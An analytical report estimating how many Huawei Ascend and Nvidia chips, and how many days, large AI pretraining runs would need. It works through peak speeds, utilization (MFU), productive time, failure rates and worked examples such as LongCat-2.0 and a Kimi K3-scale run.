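A quick calculation can reveal many of these errors. ChinaTalk says the 910C is slightly worse than an H20 for training. But Nvidia heavily cut the H20's arithmetic speed to meet export rules, and it reaches only 0.30 PFLOP/s at 8 bits. At 40% MFU, it would deliver 0.12 PFLOP/s. A 910C needs only 15% MFU to match that, and Huawei has reported about 30% on a large Ascend run. The claim is much more plausible for generating text, where the H20's fast memory matters.

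### Do four Ascends equal one Nvidia chip?

In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions, and a transcript leaked. He reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators and that they were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. People have since used four to one as a general conversion ratio.

Cunningham's comparison uses the GB300, the version of the B300 that Nvidia puts in its 72-chip racks and rates about 10% higher. The GB300 has twice the memory and twice the bandwidth of a 950DT. Its rated speed is about three times that of the 910C at 16 bits and 4.5–5.1 times that of the 950 series. For generating text, Cunningham's model estimates that a GB300 has 2.9–3.3 times the output of a 950DT, and a comparison with published benchmark results suggests three to five times. Four to one is a fair planning ratio for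 text generation, though it may slightly underrate Huawei's chips.

Cunningham estimates that the GB300 is eight to ten times as fast as the 950DT for pretraining. Its rated speed is about five times as high, so it would also have to achieve 1.6 to 2 times as large a share of its rated speed as the 950DT does. That is believable for a chip with much more mature software, but the estimate comes from a model, not from training the same network on both chips. Cunningham gives the same range for the 910C, for which the number format explains more of the gap. The rated speed of a GB300 training at 8 bits is 6.4 times that of a 910C training at 16 bits.

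Liang was most likely talking about running models, not pretraining them, and he was about right for that use. If Cunningham's range is correct, 16,000 Ascends would do the pretraining work of 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. A pretraining run planned with the four-to-one rule would then take two to two and a half times as long as expected.

### Huawei's answer: join more chips

A system's scale-up domain is the group of chips connected by its fastest links. In an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell chips, each chip can send 900 GB/s to the others, even when all of them are sending at once. Each chip can send only 100 GB/s outside the rack. Training software therefore keeps the heaviest traffic inside the domain where possible, which is easier when the domain is larger.

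Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, 12 for the chips and 4 for the switches that connect them. Copper cables can't carry such fast signals over that distance, so the design needs 6,912 optical transceivers. Each chip has about a third of the speed of a Blackwell chip, but the system has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's GB200 rack. According to Patel and colleagues, it has 1.7 times the rack's 16-bit speed, 3.6 times its memory and 2.1 times its memory bandwidth. It also draws about four times the power. Nvidia announced its own 256-chip optical system in 2022 but dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

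The next step is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which Xu announced for late 2026 with up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs in 160 cabinets and 8,000 PFLOP/s at 8 bits. leonliao, replying to ChinaTalk, argues that comparisons should use systems like this because Huawei is trying to make thousands of chips work as one machine, rather than just adding cards to an ordinary network. leonliao accepts that this approach uses more energy, is harder to engineer, and is unproven for frontier training. But a system that China can build and improve may be worth those drawbacks if it can't reliably buy the best chips.

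Relative to their computing speed, Huawei's chips have much faster links than Nvidia's. Link speed limits utilization because a chip stays fully busy only if it does at least H / β operations (its peak speed divided by its link speed) for every byte it exchanges. At 8 bits, that is 1,000 operations for a 950DT at its advertised link speed, 5,000 for a B300 exchanging data within its rack, and 45,000 for a B300 exchanging data with another rack. MoE models should benefit most from Huawei's faster links. Spreading Kimi K3's 896 experts over a 72-chip rack puts about 12 on each chip, while spreading them over 384 chips puts two or three on each, which also leaves more memory for everything else.

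Epoch AI disputes the link speed this calculation depends on. In Nvidia's rack and in CloudMatrix 384, any chip can send data to any other at full speed. According to Epoch, Huawei can't do this for thousands of chips and has to arrange the network in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 and eight pods in the full system. Each chip can put 1 TB/s into the network, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. If such traffic got only a fifth of the advertised speed, the 950DT would need the same 5,000 operations per byte as the B300.

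Huawei says that its network connects up to 8,192 chips "without convergence", meaning that the shared links have enough bandwidth for all the traffic feeding them. If that is true, the network's bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other half, should be about 4,100 TB/s. Huawei hasn't published that figure. The total of 16,000 TB/s in its announcements is just 8,192 chips times 2 TB/s, which doesn't measure the capacity of the shared links.

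There is little evidence from working systems. Meituan also grouped its LongCat chips into pods with fast internal links, and says this raised pretraining throughput by about 30%, a useful gain but far smaller than the gap between the chips. For the Atlas 950, Huawei's Xu projected 17 times the training performance of the 384-chip system from 21 times as many chips, which is about a fifth less per chip. Xu didn't specify the model or the number format, but the forecast gives no reason to expect a large domain to make each chip more productive.

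It is also unclear whether anyone has run the full-size machine. Huawei says the Atlas 950 is in large-scale commercial use, but Tom's Hardware points out that the one it showed publicly in July 2026 had 1,024 accelerators. That is the size of a single pod, so it doesn't test the layer that joins the pods. The first cluster built on the 950DT started work only in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Huawei's newest design, the Atlas 960E, launched in September (Huawei, 2026), is smaller. It joins at most 4,096 next-generation chips, half as many as the Atlas 950, and reaches the same 8,000 PFLOP/s. For an estimate of a run in 2026 or early 2027, it is safer to treat a large SuperPoD as a way to limit losses than as a source of extra speed.

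### The gap per chip to 2030

Huawei plans a new chip generation each year. In September 2026 it brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, and published figures for two later chips. The figures for the 980 are preliminary.

| Chip | Planned release | 8-bit (PFLOP/s) | 4-bit (PFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1.0 | 2 | 144 or 96 | 0.51 |
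| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2.0 | 4 | 288 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 1.8 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 3.6 |

Epoch AI had projected that Nvidia's speed lead at 4 bits would grow from 6.75 times to about 17.5 times in 2027, based on 35 PFLOP/s for Rubin and 2 PFLOP/s for the 950DT. The earlier release of the 960DT halves that lead to just under 9 times once the chip is available in quantity. For 2028, Epoch expects Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to be one to two times as fast as Rubin. Based on the Ascend 970's new figures, Nvidia's lead would then be 2.5 to 5 times at 4 bits, and 5 to 10 times at 8 bits if Rubin Ultra again runs half as fast at 8 bits as at 4.

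Most of Huawei's recent improvement is in 4-bit speed. In 2025 it promised that the 970 would reach 4 PFLOP/s at 8 bits and 8 PFLOP/s at 4 bits. The new plan raises the 4-bit figure to 14 and lowers the 8-bit figure to 3.6. That suits a company whose customers mainly need to run models, but it helps pretraining only if Chinese labs learn to train at 4 bits and the chips keep that speed during training.

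The delay in years also depends on the number format. The 960DT will be the first Ascend to match the H100 at 8 bits, more than four years after the H100 began shipping. The 970 should match the 4-bit speed of the B300, a 2025 chip, about three years after the B300 came out, but at 8 bits it will still be slower than the B200 of late 2024. Epoch summarizes the lag as three to four years until at least 2030, which fits the 4-bit figures but slightly understates the lag for 8-bit training.

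Huawei may also miss its targets. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Rubin, and its next process should raise that density by only about 20%. The rest of the 3.6-fold gain in 8-bit speed from the 950 to the 970 has to come mostly from more silicon in each package. If speed is proportional to the number of transistors, the 970 would need about 2,400 mm² of logic, compared with 800 mm² in the 950. Each added die also raises the chance that a defect ruins an expensive package.

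In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It's trying this first on phone chips, which are small and run cool, and the first Ascend to use it is due in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation, expected in 2028, will reportedly stack its logic too, on a process that packs transistors about twice as densely as Huawei's. Until the first stacked Ascend arrives, Feynman could have nearly four times as many transistors as an Ascend in the same area.

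## How much of the chips' rated speed reaches the training run

A chip's delivered speed is its peak speed multiplied by MFU and by the share of time spent on productive training. Published estimates often merge these two factors or count the same loss in both. For Huawei's chips, either mistake can change the estimate of how many chips a lab needs by a factor of two.

### Both discounts in one run

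The American company Reflection reported both discounts for the same run in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection pretrained Beam, an MoE model with 23.4 billion active parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, using 6,144 Nvidia B300s. At a steady pace, the run had an MFU of 21%, measured against the B300's 16-bit peak. After each restart, it typically took 34 minutes to return to 90% of its usual speed, and these slow periods lowered the average MFU to 18%. Productive time was 77%.

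Multiplying 18% by 77% gives an average of 14% of peak speed over calendar time. Counting operations gives nearly the same answer. Pretraining Beam took 6 × (2.34 × 10¹⁰) × (2.38 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 13% of the 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP the chips could have performed in 21.9 days at full 16-bit speed. An outsider who assumed 40% utilization would have overestimated Beam's training compute by a factor of three.

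The lost 23% comes to five days. Reflection used the cluster for something else for 1.7 of those days. The job also restarted 103 times, with a median restart time of just under ten minutes, which adds up to about 0.7 days. Longer outages and work the chips had to repeat probably account for most of the rest. Reflection then fixed several problems at once, and productive time rose to 92% for the last 3.4 days.

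Other sources separate the discounts less clearly. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery from failures, expresses the effect of failures as lost MFU, so deducting downtime from such a figure would count the failures twice. Cunningham assumes 30% MFU for Ascend chips and 40–75% productive time, but the productive-time range also allows for communication delays. Waiting for data from other chips already lowers MFU, so some of these delays may be counted twice.

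### What lowers MFU

Matrix multiplication makes up nearly all of a model's arithmetic, and chips do it close to their peak speed. MFU falls when the chips spend time on anything else.

Some of that time goes to moving data in and out of memory. Many small steps, such as converting numbers between formats, need little arithmetic but read and write a lot of data. The chips also spend time recomputing results that were discarded to save memory.

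The chips also have to communicate. In a large run, each copy of the model processes different text, and after every batch the copies exchange gradients, the calculated changes to the parameters. Within a copy, engineers may split a single layer across several chips, which then have to combine their partial results. Engineers also assign different layers to different chips, which is called pipeline parallelism, and the chips with later layers are idle until the first results reach them.

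An MoE model also has to route tokens to its experts, and if one expert gets more tokens than the others, the chips running the other experts sit idle until it finishes. The chips exchange more gradient data relative to the arithmetic they do, too. DeepSeek V4-Pro needs gradients for all 1.6 trillion of its parameters, but each token uses only 49 billion of them. A dense model of the same size would do about 33 times as much arithmetic per token for the same volume of gradients.

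The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute measured these losses while training V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs. According to its report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), communication took up 52% of the chips' working time before the team optimized the software. Nearly half of the communication time went to exchanging gradients and combining partial results, and more than a third went to passing data between pipeline stages. Routing tokens to experts took only a seventh, because the links in Huawei's CloudMatrix system are fast.

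Matrix multiplication took only a third of the remaining 48% of the time, so the chips were multiplying matrices for about 16% of the total time. This fits the measured MFU of 11.7%. The slowest operation was the backward pass of V4's sparse attention, which took 17% of computing time, mostly to move data.

Training in 8-bit formats usually lowers MFU further, even though it makes the run faster. Suppose a chip in a 16-bit run multiplies at full speed for a share m of the time and does other things for the rest. Switching to 8 bits halves the multiplication time. If nothing else speeds up, the run takes 1 − m/2 as long, and

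8-bit MFU = (m/2) / (1 − m/2) = m / (2 − m).

A 16-bit MFU of 40% becomes an 8-bit MFU of 25%, although the run finishes in 20% less time. In practice, MFU can fall less than this, because 8-bit numbers also take less time to move.

DeepSeek trained V3, an earlier MoE model with 37 billion active parameters, mostly in 8-bit formats. It reported 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.66 million H800-hours of pretraining, which works out to 17% of the H800's 8-bit peak. The same throughput is 35% of the 16-bit peak, so an MFU figure is of little use without the number format.

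### Measured values

Most of the high figures come from dense models. Meta's Llama 3 reached 38–43% (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*). ByteDance reported 55% for its MegaScale training system, and Huawei more than 50% for its dense Pangu Ultra. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30% for the much sparser model that followed.

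| Model | Chips | Type of model | Reported MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaScale test model (2024) | 12,288 Nvidia GPUs | 175 billion parameters, dense | 55% |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Up to 16,384 H100s | 405 billion, dense | 38–43% |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | Up to 512 A100s | 16 billion, 3 billion active | 21% |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 B300s | 501 billion, 23 billion active | 18% |
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | 8,192 Ascends | 135 billion, dense | Over 50% |
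| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | About 6,000 Ascends | 718 billion, 39 billion active | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, post-training (2026) | Ascend 910Cs | 1.6 trillion, 49 billion active | 34% |

Epoch AI found that hardware utilization had risen by about 10% a year, but it had data for only 22 models. The newer MoE runs in the table don't continue that trend. *EngGPT2* reports that the model's utilization peaked at 31%, and that its average fell to 14% in training on long texts and 8% in a later stage. Beam's utilization fell to 8% when Reflection trained it on texts of 512,000 tokens. These later stages use far fewer tokens than pretraining, so they matter little for the main run, but using an MFU figure from one of them would badly underestimate how much of the chips' rated speed pretraining reaches.

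The 30% for Pangu Ultra MoE needs care, because Cunningham and others use it as the standard figure for Ascend. Huawei also reported the run's speed, 1.46 million tokens per second. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that is

6 × (3.9 × 10¹⁰) × (1.46 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s,

or 5.7 × 10¹³ per chip. Huawei's simulations for the project model the Ascend 910B, whose versions have peak speeds of 2.8 to 4.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The run therefore used only 14–20% of peak by this rule.

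Huawei's figures seem consistent with each other. Before optimization, it reported 18.9% MFU and 0.61 million tokens per second on about 4,000 chips. After optimization, MFU and tokens per second per chip were both 1.6 times as high. The difference must therefore lie in what Huawei counts as the model's arithmetic. Counting attention would explain part of it, as would counting an extra layer that trains the model to predict more than one token ahead. An estimator who calculates the target as 6 × P × D should use 14–20% here, because using 30% would overstate the chips' speed by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1.

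The 34% for V4-Pro comes from post-training stages that use the same forward and backward passes as pretraining, so it is a fair guide to what a 910C can do. It is a weaker guide to a run on tens of thousands of chips, where exchanging gradients takes longer. The team also reached 34% only after a lot of work on the software. The open-source recipe they started from reached a third of that.

### Why failures grow with the number of chips

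In ordinary training, every chip has to finish its part of a batch before the next batch can begin. If one server fails, all the chips stop until the run restarts from its last saved checkpoint. If each server fails r times a day on average, a run on N servers fails N × r times a day, so doubling the number of servers halves the average time between failures.

Kokolis and colleagues tested this on 11 months of data from two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s between them. Jobs on eight GPUs ran for 47.7 days on average before a hardware failure, and jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for 7.9 hours. For 16,384 GPUs they projected 1.8 hours. Their formula for a long run with no queueing is

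productive time ≈ 1 − N × r × (u + s/2),

where u is the time a restart takes and s is the time between checkpoints. A failure comes halfway between two checkpoints on average, which is why s is halved. The formula works only if the loss per failure is much shorter than the time between failures.

In the less reliable of the two clusters, 1,000 servers had 6.5 failures a day. At that rate, a run on 16,000 GPUs, or 2,000 servers, would fail 13 times a day. With hourly checkpoints and five-minute restarts, each failure loses an average of 35 minutes, so about 70% of the run's time is productive. Saving checkpoints every five minutes raises that to 93%, provided that training can continue while the chips save them.

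Llama 3's main run had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one every 2.8 hours. That is 4.2 a day per 1,000 servers, between the rates of the two research clusters (2.3 and 6.5). Meta still reported more than 90% productive time, so it must have lost less than 17 minutes per interruption on average.

Meta has since done better on a larger cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95–97% productive time for a job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Faulty HBM was the most common cause, at 23%. Numerical errors caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers after investigations that took hours to days.

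Salpekar and colleagues expect a 100,000-GPU run using the same approach to fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Restarts take longer on larger clusters partly because the GPUs have to reconnect to each other, which takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. To reduce the lost time, Meta divides the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so a server failure stops only one group. This raises productive time to 80%.

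The 44% depends heavily on the failure rate. At eight GPUs per server, a failure every 18 minutes is 6.4 failures a day per 1,000 servers, nearly three times the rate Meta measured at 32,000 GPUs. At Meta's rate, the larger cluster would have a failure every 50 minutes, and the ordinary method would also achieve about 80%.

Nobody has published a comparable failure rate for a large Ascend cluster, but Cunningham's estimate of 40–75% productive time can be checked against the rates for Meta's two clusters. At the less reliable cluster's rate of 6.5 failures a day per 1,000 servers, a run on 50,000 Ascends, in 6,250 servers of eight, would stop every 35 minutes. Productive time would be 75% if each stop lost 9 minutes and 40% if it lost 21. At the more reliable cluster's rate of 2.3 failures a day per 1,000 servers, the run would stop every 100 minutes, and losing ten minutes each time would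 leave 90% productive time. Cunningham's range is therefore reasonable if the Ascend cluster fails as often as Meta's less reliable one, but too pessimistic if it matches the more reliable one.

Ascend systems may fail more often than Nvidia's. Epoch AI points out that Huawei's large systems need more switches and optical modules than an Nvidia rack, so they have more parts that can fail. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70%, but Cunningham notes that it gives no starting figure.

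### CANN, CUDA and DeepSeek's failed attempt

Much of the difference between Ascend and Nvidia comes from software. Nvidia's CUDA translates a training program into instructions for the chip and provides fast, well-tested versions of common operations. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is far less mature. American labs have spent years running demanding workloads on Nvidia's chips and finding problems that Nvidia then fixed, while Huawei has had much less of this help.

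The clearest failure is DeepSeek's attempt to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model, on Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and it went back to Nvidia. MFU and productive time don't account for this kind of failure because both describe a run that eventually finishes. An estimate of the chips needed for a successful run on Ascend therefore leaves out the chance that the lab will have to start again on other hardware.

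One researcher in Shanghai has estimated that moving training to Ascend adds at least 50% to the time and cost. If all the extra time came from slower training, delivered speed would be at least a third lower than on the original chips. But some of that time probably goes to rewriting code before the run begins, which delays the model without requiring more chips.

The best evidence on the other side is Meituan's completed training run for LongCat-2.0, which used more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The company says the run finished without a rollback, which is a return to an earlier checkpoint after training goes wrong. It also describes systems for detecting random memory errors. Cunningham calls the account feasible and internally consistent but says it can't be independently verified. The run shows that large-scale training on Chinese chips can succeed, but its efficiency is unknown because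 Meituan hasn't published its utilization, failure rate or time lost to restarts.

The work on Pangu and V4-Pro suggests that better software can recover much of the lost speed. When training Pangu Ultra MoE, the chips had often been waiting for the CPUs that send them instructions. Fixing this raised MFU by 16%, and using memory better raised it by about as much. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that similar changes raised a smaller model's MFU by 35%. For V4-Pro, the Shenzhen team built an AI agent that rewrites slow operations for Ascend. It made V4's sparse attention 9–24% faster and one simpler operation almost 12 times as fast.

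These gains don't all carry over to the next model. V4's attention was slow on Ascend because it was new, and a lab that changes its architecture again may have to do the same work again. Other people have often already done more of that work for Nvidia chips. Epoch thinks Chinese labs could give Huawei the kind of feedback that helped Nvidia, since export controls push more of their work onto Ascend, but says the labs still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

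### Values to use

The values below are for pretraining a large MoE model on tens of thousands of chips. They apply when the target is calculated as 6 × P × D and the peak speed is the one rated for the number format used in the run.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia MFU, 16-bit | 18% | 30% | 40% |
| Nvidia MFU, 8-bit | 10% | 18% | 25% |
| Ascend MFU (910B or 910C at 16 bits, 950DT at 8 bits) | 12% | 20% | 30% |
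| Nvidia productive time | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Ascend productive time | 50% | 75% | 90% |

For Nvidia at 16 bits, the low value comes from Beam, and the high value is close to that of Llama 3, a dense model. Each 8-bit value is m / (2 − m), where m is the 16-bit value in the row above, and the middle one is close to DeepSeek V3's 17%. For productive time, Beam's whole run supports the low figure, Beam's run after its fixes and Llama 3 support the middle one, and Meta's 32,000-GPU job supports the high one.

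The low MFU value for Ascend is what the Shenzhen team got from the open-source recipe. The middle value is at the top of the range calculated for Pangu Ultra MoE, which assumes that software has improved since 2025. The high value is slightly below the optimized V4-Pro result. The 75% figure for productive time assumes that a Chinese lab's first very large Ascend run goes about as well as Beam's did. The low value for productive time is above Cunningham's 40% because MFU already includes communication delays.

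Nobody has published an MFU for pretraining on the 950DT, so using the 910C's range for it is a judgement. The 950DT's 8-bit peak is 28% higher than the 910C's 16-bit peak, its memory is 25% faster, and its links are rated at two and a half times the speed. Its arithmetic units should therefore wait for data about as often as the 910C's do. Switching to 8-bit training usually lowers MFU because the same chip's arithmetic speed doubles while nothing else gets faster.

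With the middle values, an Ascend chip averages 15% of its peak speed over calendar time, and an Nvidia chip averages 27% at 16-bit precision or 16% at 8-bit. For Ascend, the two low values together give 6%, and the two high values give 27%. Both are extreme cases, because a run would have to do badly on both factors or well on both.

At the middle values, a B300 is about five times as fast as a 950DT in 8-bit pretraining. If the Ascend MFU were 12% and everything else stayed at its middle value, the B300 would be eight times as fast. Cunningham's figure of eight to ten times for the similar GB300 is therefore reasonable for a lab that runs Huawei's chips without much tuning.

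## Calculating the number of chips and the days needed

With a target in FLOP and a delivered speed for each chip, the hardware formula gives the number of chips directly:

chips = target FLOP ÷ (delivered speed per chip × seconds of running).

It often helps to work out the number of chip-days first, because a lab can then trade chips against time. A million chip-days is 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 50,000 chips for 20. The full procedure is:

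1. Calculate the target as 6 × active parameters × training tokens.
2. Choose the number format for the run and find the chip's peak speed in that format, without sparsity.
3. Multiply the peak speed by an MFU for the same format, and then by productive time, to get the delivered speed.
4. Divide the target by the delivered speed and by 86,400, the number of seconds in a day. The result is in chip-days.
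5. Divide the chip-days by the number of days available to get chips, or by the number of chips available to get days.
6. Compare the size of the cluster with the ones that supplied the MFU and productive time. If it is several times larger, lower both values and repeat steps 3 to 5.

### Testing the procedure on LongCat-2.0

LongCat-2.0 is the best available test, since Meituan has disclosed its active parameters, its training tokens and the approximate number of chips. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports that the company put the number at 50,000. In its technical post, Meituan writes "over 50K AI ASICs" and doesn't name a supplier. The devices had less memory than an 80 GB H800, which suggests they were Huawei's 64 GB Ascend 910B.

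CSET lists one version of that chip, the 910B3, at 313 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats. With 30% MFU and 75% productive time,

delivered speed = (3.13 × 10¹⁴) × 0.30 × 0.75 ≈ 7.0 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

LongCat's 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then take

(1.0 × 10²⁵) ÷ (7.0 × 10¹³ × 86,400) ≈ 1.7 million chip-days,

or 33 days on 50,000 chips. Cunningham gives the same two figures as his base case. He doesn't say which 910B he assumed, and other inputs fit equally well. The fastest 910B, at 400 trillion FLOP/s, gives the same result with 58% productive time.

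Reproducing the estimate doesn't show that it is right, but two rough disclosures limit how fast the chips can have run. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's post, reports that pretraining took more than a month. Using at least 50,000 chips for at least 30 days implies an average of at most about 7.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per chip, just above Cunningham's figure. Meituan's model card also mentions "millions of accelerator-days". Taken literally, that is at least two million, or 40 days on 50,000 chips, which would lower the limit to 5.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per chip.

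The 33-day estimate is therefore probably a little too short. An MFU of 20%, the middle value for Ascend chips, would give 2.5 million chip-days and a run of about seven weeks, which fits both disclosures better.

It's also not certain that the chips were 910Bs. The newer 910C has 128 GB of memory in total, but *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes it as two identical dies in one package, and *Ascend to Science* (2026) gives each die 64 GB and 379 trillion FLOP/s. If Meituan counted each die as a device, the 910C fits the memory clue too. Meituan grouped its machines into superpods of up to 48, which matches the 48 servers in a CloudMatrix 384 system, each with eight 910Cs. Tabbit adds that users guessed the 910C because Meituan's post thanks Huawei's communication library, but that library runs on both chips.

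The delivered speed per device hardly depends on which chip LongCat used, because it follows from the compute target, the number of devices and the length of the run. The share of peak speed does depend on the chip. A delivered speed of 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s is 22% of a 910B3's peak, 18% of a 910C die's and 9% of a whole 910C package's. LongCat is therefore a fairly good guide to what 50,000 Chinese accelerators can do together, but a poor one to the efficiency of any particular chip.

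The run also doesn't show how the losses divide between MFU and productive time. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives 98.48% "time availability" for an earlier model, which trained on 20 trillion tokens within 30 days. If LongCat-2.0 did as well, a 910B3 would have needed an MFU of only 23% to deliver 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. However, the 98.48% may include time the chips spent repeating work.

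### A Kimi K3-scale run on Ascend 950DTs

For a target of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. He also gives 27,000 chips for a 90-day run and about 81,000 for a 30-day one. All three combinations come to roughly 2.45 million chip-days, which implies

delivered speed = (2.4 × 10²⁵) ÷ (2.45 × 10⁶ × 86,400) ≈ 1.13 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

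This is 11% of the 950DT's 8-bit peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and about 23% of its 16-bit peak. Huawei's specification for a 64-chip cabinet works out to 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip at 16 bits and 9.2 × 10¹⁴ at 8 bits, so the 16-bit speed is slightly more than half the 8-bit speed.

Cunningham seems to have rated the chip for a 16-bit run, even though it supports 8-bit training. Multiplying his MFU of 30% by 75%, the top of his range for productive time, gives 22.5%, close to the 23%. Applied to a 16-bit peak of 5 × 10¹⁴, that gives almost exactly his estimate of 1.13 × 10¹⁴.

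Applying the same 22.5% to the 8-bit peak would be too optimistic, because Huawei reported the 30% for older Ascends training at 16 bits. It would give 25 days instead of 49. If only the matrix multiplication speeds up, a 16-bit MFU of 30% becomes 18% at 8 bits, and the run takes 85% as long as at 16 bits, or 42 days.

The middle values for Ascend chips, 20% MFU at 8 bits and 75% productive time, give a delivered speed of 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a run of 37 days. Cunningham's estimate of 49 days is more cautious, which seems reasonable because nobody has published a large pretraining run on the 950DT. It also suits a lab that stays with 16-bit training because it doesn't yet trust the chip's low-precision arithmetic.

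The ends of his range are harder to defend if the run uses 16 bits. Finishing in 33 days would require averaging 34% of the 16-bit peak, including downtime. The Shenzhen team that tuned DeepSeek V4-Pro for the 910C reached 34% before counting downtime, and only in post-training. An 8-bit run could finish that quickly with an MFU of 22%, which is much more believable. Taking 146 days would mean averaging 7.6% of the 16-bit peak, for example with 19% MFU and 40% productive time. A lab would probably stop such a slow run to fix the software rather than continue for five months.

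### Larger targets, and the same runs on Nvidia chips

The chip-days needed rise in proportion to the compute target. At Cunningham's implied speed, a 90-day run needs 113,000 Ascend 950DTs to reach 10²⁶ FLOP and 1.5 million to reach the speculative scale of the largest 2026 models.

For Nvidia's B300, the middle values for 8-bit training are 18% MFU and 90% productive time:

delivered speed = (4.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.18 × 0.90 ≈ 7.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

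A well-tuned run could be faster. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's training software, reports 1,233 trillion FLOP/s per GB300 when training DeepSeek-V3, about 25% of the chip's 8-bit peak. The tests forced the model to spread tokens evenly over its experts, which a real run can't fully do, so this figure is closer to a maximum than an average. With 90% productive time, the speed would be 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, and 50,000 GB300s would finish a K3-scale run in five days, the same as Cunningham's estimate.

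| Target (FLOP) | Ascend 950DT chip-days | Ascend 950DTs for 90 days | B300s for 90 days, middle values | GB300s for 90 days, Nvidia's tested speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ (Kimi K3) | 2.45 million | 27,000 | 4,200 | 2,800 |
| 10²⁶ | 10.2 million | 113,000 | 18,000 | 12,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 51 million | 570,000 | 88,000 | 58,000 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ (largest 2026 models, speculative) | 133 million | 1.5 million | 230,000 | 150,000 |

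A lab needs about six 950DTs to replace one B300 at the middle values for Nvidia, or about ten to replace one GB300 at its tested speed. If the 950DT ran at 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, every figure in the Ascend columns would fall by a quarter, and 10²⁶ FLOP would take 86,000 chips.

DeepSeek's disclosed figures for V3 imply that each H800, an older Nvidia chip, delivered about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At that speed, 9,000 H800s could complete a K3-scale run in 90 days, a third of the number of 950DTs needed. The real number of H800s would probably be somewhat higher, because K3 is much larger than V3 and would put more strain on the H800's slow links.

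The two largest Ascend figures are best read as minimums because they assume 75% productive time, and frequent server failures could lower that. A cluster of 570,000 chips has about 71,000 servers. A server would fail every three minutes at the failure rate of the less reliable of Meta's two research clusters, and every nine minutes at the rate of the better one. Even at the better rate, a run in which each failure stops every chip would make almost no progress. The lab would need a method like Meta's newer one, which stops only the group of chips containing the failed server.

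A cluster of that size is also larger than any Huawei has announced for this chip. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* reports that Huawei's planned SuperCluster joins 64 SuperPoDs, with just over 520,000 950DT chips in total. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026. By comparison, the 27,000 chips for a K3-scale run would fill a little more than three SuperPoDs.

### Changing one input at a time

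The next table starts from a 90-day, K3-scale run on 950DTs and changes one input in each row. The starting speed of 1.13 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip is the chip's peak 8-bit speed multiplied by 15% MFU and 75% productive time.

| Input | Change | Ascend 950DTs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 27,000 |
| MFU | 12% instead of 15% | 34,000 |
| MFU | 30% instead of 15% | 14,000 |
| Productive time | 50% instead of 75% | 41,000 |
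| Productive time | 90% instead of 75% | 23,000 |
| 8-bit peak speed | 0.92 instead of 1.0 PFLOP/s | 30,000 |
| Training text | 15.5 trillion tokens (9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | 11,000 |
| Training text | 70 trillion tokens (4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | 50,000 |
| Duration | 30 days instead of 90 | 82,000 |
| Duration | 180 days instead of 90 | 14,000 |

Apart from duration, which the lab chooses, the largest source of uncertainty is the size of K3's training corpus, which is unpublished. Plausible sizes change the answer by a factor of 4.5, compared with 2.5 for MFU and 1.8 for productive time. A reliable token count would therefore improve the estimate for K3 more than another benchmark of Huawei's chips would.

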